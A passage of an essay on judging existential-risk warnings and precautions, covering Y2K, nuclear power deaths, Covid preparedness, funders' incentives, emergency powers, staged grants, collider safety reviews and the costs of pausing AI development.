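In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might confuse 2000 with 1900. Organisations around the world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong when 2000 began. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for this to a salesman of elephant repellent who cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. His best evidence is that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no problems either.

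A forum post, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, replies with findings from a documentary about the Y2K bug. The US Senate's final report concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30%. According to the documentary, the repairs also helped financial markets reopen quickly after 11 September, but most embedded chips didn't need fixing.

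The countries that did nothing are an imperfect comparison, because many of them depended less on computers and some of their software came from suppliers who had already repaired it. The bug did cause some failures. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them got the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. That was serious for those women, but much less severe than the plane crashes people had feared.

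The first Y2K repairs, to banks and power companies, were probably well worth the money, but the last ones probably weren't. If the Senate was right, the waste was around $30 billion, far less than Pinker implies. The spending stopped in January 2000, when everyone could see whether the danger had passed. Neither homeland security nor AI safety has a date when funders will learn whether the alarm was false, and the extra spending on homeland security was still $75 billion a year a decade after the September 11 attacks.

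### Nuclear power and the fuels burned instead

Precautions against nuclear power have probably killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. Its estimate for nuclear power is about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

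After Fukushima, Germany immediately closed several reactors and decided to phase out the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because power stations burned more fossil fuel. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while more than 2,000 people died from the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath. Replacing reactors with fossil fuels also worsens climate change, one of Pinker's documented problems.

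Averages can mislead if the worst accident hasn't happened yet. But the world's reactors produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, and producing the same amount from coal would kill about 66,000 people. The World Health Organization estimates that Chernobyl may eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. It would take about 16 Chernobyls a year to make nuclear power as deadly as coal. Countries build few reactors partly out of fear, but also because reactors are very expensive, and some of that expense pays for safety measures that people would want anyway.

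### The warnings that people ignored

Fukushima is also an example of the opposite error, failing to prepare for a real danger. In 2008 the company that ran the plant calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it didn't raise the sea wall. Three years later, a wave of about that height flooded the reactors' emergency generators.

Covid is the most expensive example. In 2016 an international commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine put the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year and recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year, or about 65 cents a person, on preparedness. In September 2019 another international panel warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. Governments did little, and Covid then cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, enough to fund the commission's programme for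 3,500 years.

This doesn't prove that the programme would have stopped Covid. In 2019 a well-known index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic, and both had high death rates. But if the programme had cut Covid's cost to the United States by even 1%, the savings would have covered 35 years of worldwide spending on it.

People choose examples of false alarms and ignored warnings after they know what happened. If governments spend heavily and no disaster follows, the warning looks like a false alarm, even if the spending prevented one. Ignored warnings make the list only when the disaster happens, and hardly anyone remembers those that people ignored without harm. Even pandemic preparedness has an example among the false alarms, because in 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread.

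Suppose experts warn of 200 dangers, give each a 1% chance, and are exactly right about those probabilities. About 198 of the disasters won't happen. Studying only the false alarms, or only the disasters that did happen, wouldn't show whether the experts exaggerated. To find out, someone would have to collect every warning before the outcome was known, along with its stated probability and the cost of the precautions. The 2022 forecasting tournament did part of this, but its questions about extinction run to 2100.

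### Who gains from an alarm

Pinker thinks that commentators exaggerate because there is a "market" for gravitas, where predicting doom seems responsible and declining to do so seems naive. Researchers may also have money at stake. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists large gifts to the field from a few technology billionaires. Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021. A researcher who lives on such grants could lose her job if she concluded that AI is harmless.

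The same is true of a scientist who concludes that a promising Alzheimer's drug doesn't work, so the incentive alone doesn't show that anyone's estimate is wrong. But it is a reason to ask people whose income doesn't depend on the answer. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave human extinction from AI about an eighth of the probability that AI experts did. The experts may have given higher estimates because they had more to gain from a high number, or because they knew more about AI.

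Insurance premiums are another possible guide to risk, since insurers lose money if they underestimate it and customers if they overestimate it. Mueller and Stewart found that in 2009 the typical premium to insure a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, which implies an annual chance of destruction below 1 in 30,000. However, federal law required the government to pay part of the losses from a large attack, so insurers could charge less than the full risk warranted. This is moral hazard in the economist's sense, because taxpayers bear part of the cost if an owner or insurer is careless.

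An AI company's dire warnings can impress investors, as Marcus complained, but they can also bring regulators and frighten customers. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that belief matters more than money. He thinks people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning the race to superintelligence care less about the damage they do on the way. He calls OpenAI's experiments before the attack on Hugging Face reckless, though he allows that OpenAI's hopes of going public may also have played a part. If he is right, talk of extinction can make a company less careful even when everyone there believes it.

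A foundation can create moral hazard too. Suppose an AI company would have spent $100 million testing its own models, but a foundation offers to pay instead. If the company accepts and puts its own $100 million into building a more powerful model, the grant has added no safety and has sped up the AI race. The foundation could require the company to match its grant, much as insurers make customers pay part of a claim. Or it could fund only work the company would never pay for, such as independent research into whether the company's products should be on sale.

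### When the response does the harm

Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes that study existential risk. In the revised version of their paper (2024), they argue that the worst outcome of this research is that people trying to reduce the risks make them worse or create new ones, rather than that money is wasted.

Cremer and Kemp's main concern is emergency powers, which governments often keep after the emergency is over. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after 11 September, and it still underpins much of the country's surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led Americans to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. If a government can justify emergency powers by pointing to terrorism,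 it can use the threat of extinction to justify more extreme ones.

They use Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an example. Bostrom imagined someone inventing a weapon so cheap and destructive that any of millions of people could devastate civilisation. He argued that humanity might need worldwide surveillance to survive. Everyone could wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for signs of trouble and sent police or drones.

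Defenders answer that Bostrom was describing what one imaginary world would require, and that he discussed the danger of tyranny himself. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the idea in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a talk with more than 2.5 million views. Politicians may well remember the surveillance and forget his conditions. But this is a prediction about misuse, and Cremer and Kemp don't name a government that has misused his argument this way.

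They also complain that the field rarely asks how to stop dangerous technology, because many of its leading thinkers believe humanity needs advanced technology to reach its potential. This point was stronger in 2021, before the Future of Life Institute called in a March 2023 open letter for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Ord's *The Precipice* also tells readers not to exaggerate the risks, be fanatical or take irreversible actions on their own.

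In a related defence, Häggström says that he and most other advocates ask for only a moderate amount of research. The philosopher Christian Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, answers that their reasoning doesn't explain this moderation. If extinction is bad enough to justify studying a vague possibility, it seems bad enough to justify studying it a little more, and then a little more, until the risk has swallowed every other project like a black hole. Häggström may be sincere, but a funder still needs a reason to stop at a moderate amount.

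Cremer and Kemp want a democratic remedy, with deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens approving policies for reducing existential risk, partly because citizens would never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. Elections alone are not enough to prevent overreactions. The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and about seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began. An assembly that hears evidence for several weekends might do better than frightened voters, but it would be slow in an emergency.

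### A separate budget for each moral outlook

A private foundation can adopt its own limits without waiting for an assembly. In 2016 Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, proposed "worldview diversification". A worldview is a set of beliefs about what matters and how to judge evidence, such as the view that future people count as much as present ones. The funder gives a substantial budget to each worldview it finds plausible, rather than averaging them all into one calculation, and looks for the best grants within each budget. As with splitting the money between decision rules, this prevents a single huge number from determining how the whole budget is spent.

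In 2018 Karnofsky expected longtermist causes to get at least half of the money available to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and straightforward charity of the kind GiveWell recommends to get about a tenth. The organization still funds several causes, including farm animal welfare, but the cut in its GiveWell grants shows that the shares can change a lot.

The number of lives lost under this policy depends on who is right, and anyone certain of one worldview will think the policy is terrible. If the foundation gives $50 million to bed nets and $50 million to ordinary AI grants, it saves about 14,100 people now alive, compared with 20,000 if it spends everything on nets. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, it saves five billion fewer expected lives than if it spends everything on AI.

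Trustees can tell that dividing the budget among worldviews is failing if the shares change whenever somebody makes a persuasive speech, or if staff relabel grants to get around the limits. For example, a longtermist who classifies a shelter for surviving a global catastrophe as "global health" defeats the purpose of the limits. The opposite failure is to keep spending a worldview's share after its good projects have run out.

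### Stages and written stopping conditions

Munthe observes that people hesitate to start a huge project with no clear end, but once they have started, they keep finding reasons to continue. He therefore suggests setting end points and exit points before the work begins. Their exact position will be somewhat arbitrary, but he accepts this because a reasonable limit in roughly the right place is better than none.

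Here is how the foundation might divide its $100 million for AI safety. The figures and conditions are illustrative.

| Stage | Money | Condition for going on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 million | Researchers outside the project can reproduce its main results |
| Years 2–3 | $30 million | At least one AI company uses the method without payment from the foundation |
| Years 4–6 | $60 million | Any further grant needs a new application |

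Before it starts the last stage, the foundation could also ask outsiders whether spending $60 million would still lower the risk of extinction by at least 1.5 in a million. If the reduction would be smaller, spending the money on bed nets would save more people alive today.

Funding work in stages has drawbacks. A good scientist may not leave a secure job for a project that could close in a year, and if the danger arrives in two years, most of the money will still be unspent. Ending funding can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security was roughly what Munthe recommends, and it left organisations across the field looking for new funding.

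The clearest sign of failure is that trustees rewrite a condition after a project misses it. One such change may be reasonable, because people learn things in three years that they couldn't have known at the start. But a foundation that has made forty staged grants and never stopped one probably doesn't have real stopping conditions.

### Outside review, and the chance that the argument is wrong

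Physicists have the most experience reviewing an improbable extinction risk before taking it. In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to investigate. CERN, the European physics laboratory, did the same for its larger collider and published its main review in 2008.

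The reviewers' main argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying either. One objection was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The CERN reviewers answered that very dense stars would have trapped even the fast ones, and astronomers still observe such stars.

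Four of the five people who wrote the CERN review worked at CERN, so they had an interest in finding the machine safe. A committee of outside scientists then checked their work. Reviewers can also be careless about what counts as safe. One assessment of the Brookhaven collider put the chance of disaster below 1 in 50 million and described this as reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 that, with six billion people alive, this still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths.

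In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem. A risk assessment tells you the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument might contain a mistake. The full calculation is:

Chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" used estimates of how many published papers deserve retraction to suggest that perhaps one scientific argument in 1,000, or even one in 100, has a serious flaw. Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the review is flawed. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure. Experts made such a mistake in 1954, when American physicists misunderstood how one form of lithium would react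 in a hydrogen bomb test. They expected a yield of about five megatons, but it was 15.

Price advises sceptics of AI risk to allow for being wrong. His argument has the same form, and again it doesn't support someone who worries about gerbils. Even if someone found a mistake in a proof that gerbils are harmless, there would still be no reason to expect gerbils to kill everyone.

Reviewers should be equally suspicious of estimates that favour a grant. If there is a 90% chance that the early AI grant rests on a mistake and achieves nothing, its expected lives saved fall from 41,000 to 4,100, and bed nets become the better choice. The best protection is to look for a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

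A review costs little compared with a multibillion-dollar collider, though it could take a large part of a small grant. A review fails if all its members come from the field that wants the money, or if nobody acts on its findings. Congress asked for a review of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis, and a committee spent nearly two years on it. In 2010 the committee reported that most of the department's analyses deserved only low confidence. Mueller and Stewart report that the committee knew of no efforts to fix the problems.

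### Counting the harm that precautions do

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strongest forms of the precautionary principle, under which people must avoid an action unless they can show it is safe. He argues that such a rule forbids everything, because doing nothing has risks too. For example, a government that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents has to accept the deaths from burning coal instead.

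In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Cass Sunstein defends taking special precautions against catastrophes without waiting for proof, even when nobody can give a reliable probability. But he argues that officials must consider the risks on all sides, including those they create, and should choose the cheapest measures that work. They should list the likely harms of acting and of not acting, and scrutinize both equally.

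Airport security shows how much people can miss when they skip this step. Longer queues and higher costs lead some travellers to drive short distances instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this causes at least 500 extra road deaths a year in the United States. By comparison, in the years after 11 September, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. The new checks may still have been worthwhile if they prevented many attacks, but the road deaths should have been part of the decision.

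Sunstein's rule takes time to apply, and it can favour the harms that are easiest to count. An economist can estimate the harm from delaying a medicine much more easily than the chance that a future AI escapes control. The rule is failing if the list of harms always supports what the agency already wanted to do, or if it gives figures for the harms on one side and only the word "catastrophe" for those on the other.

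The rule also applies to AI. Suppose governments stop AI development for a year, and this delays by a year a treatment that would prevent half of all deaths from dementia. On current figures, about 900,000 more people would die because of the delay. If we count just the people now alive, the pause is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 9,000.
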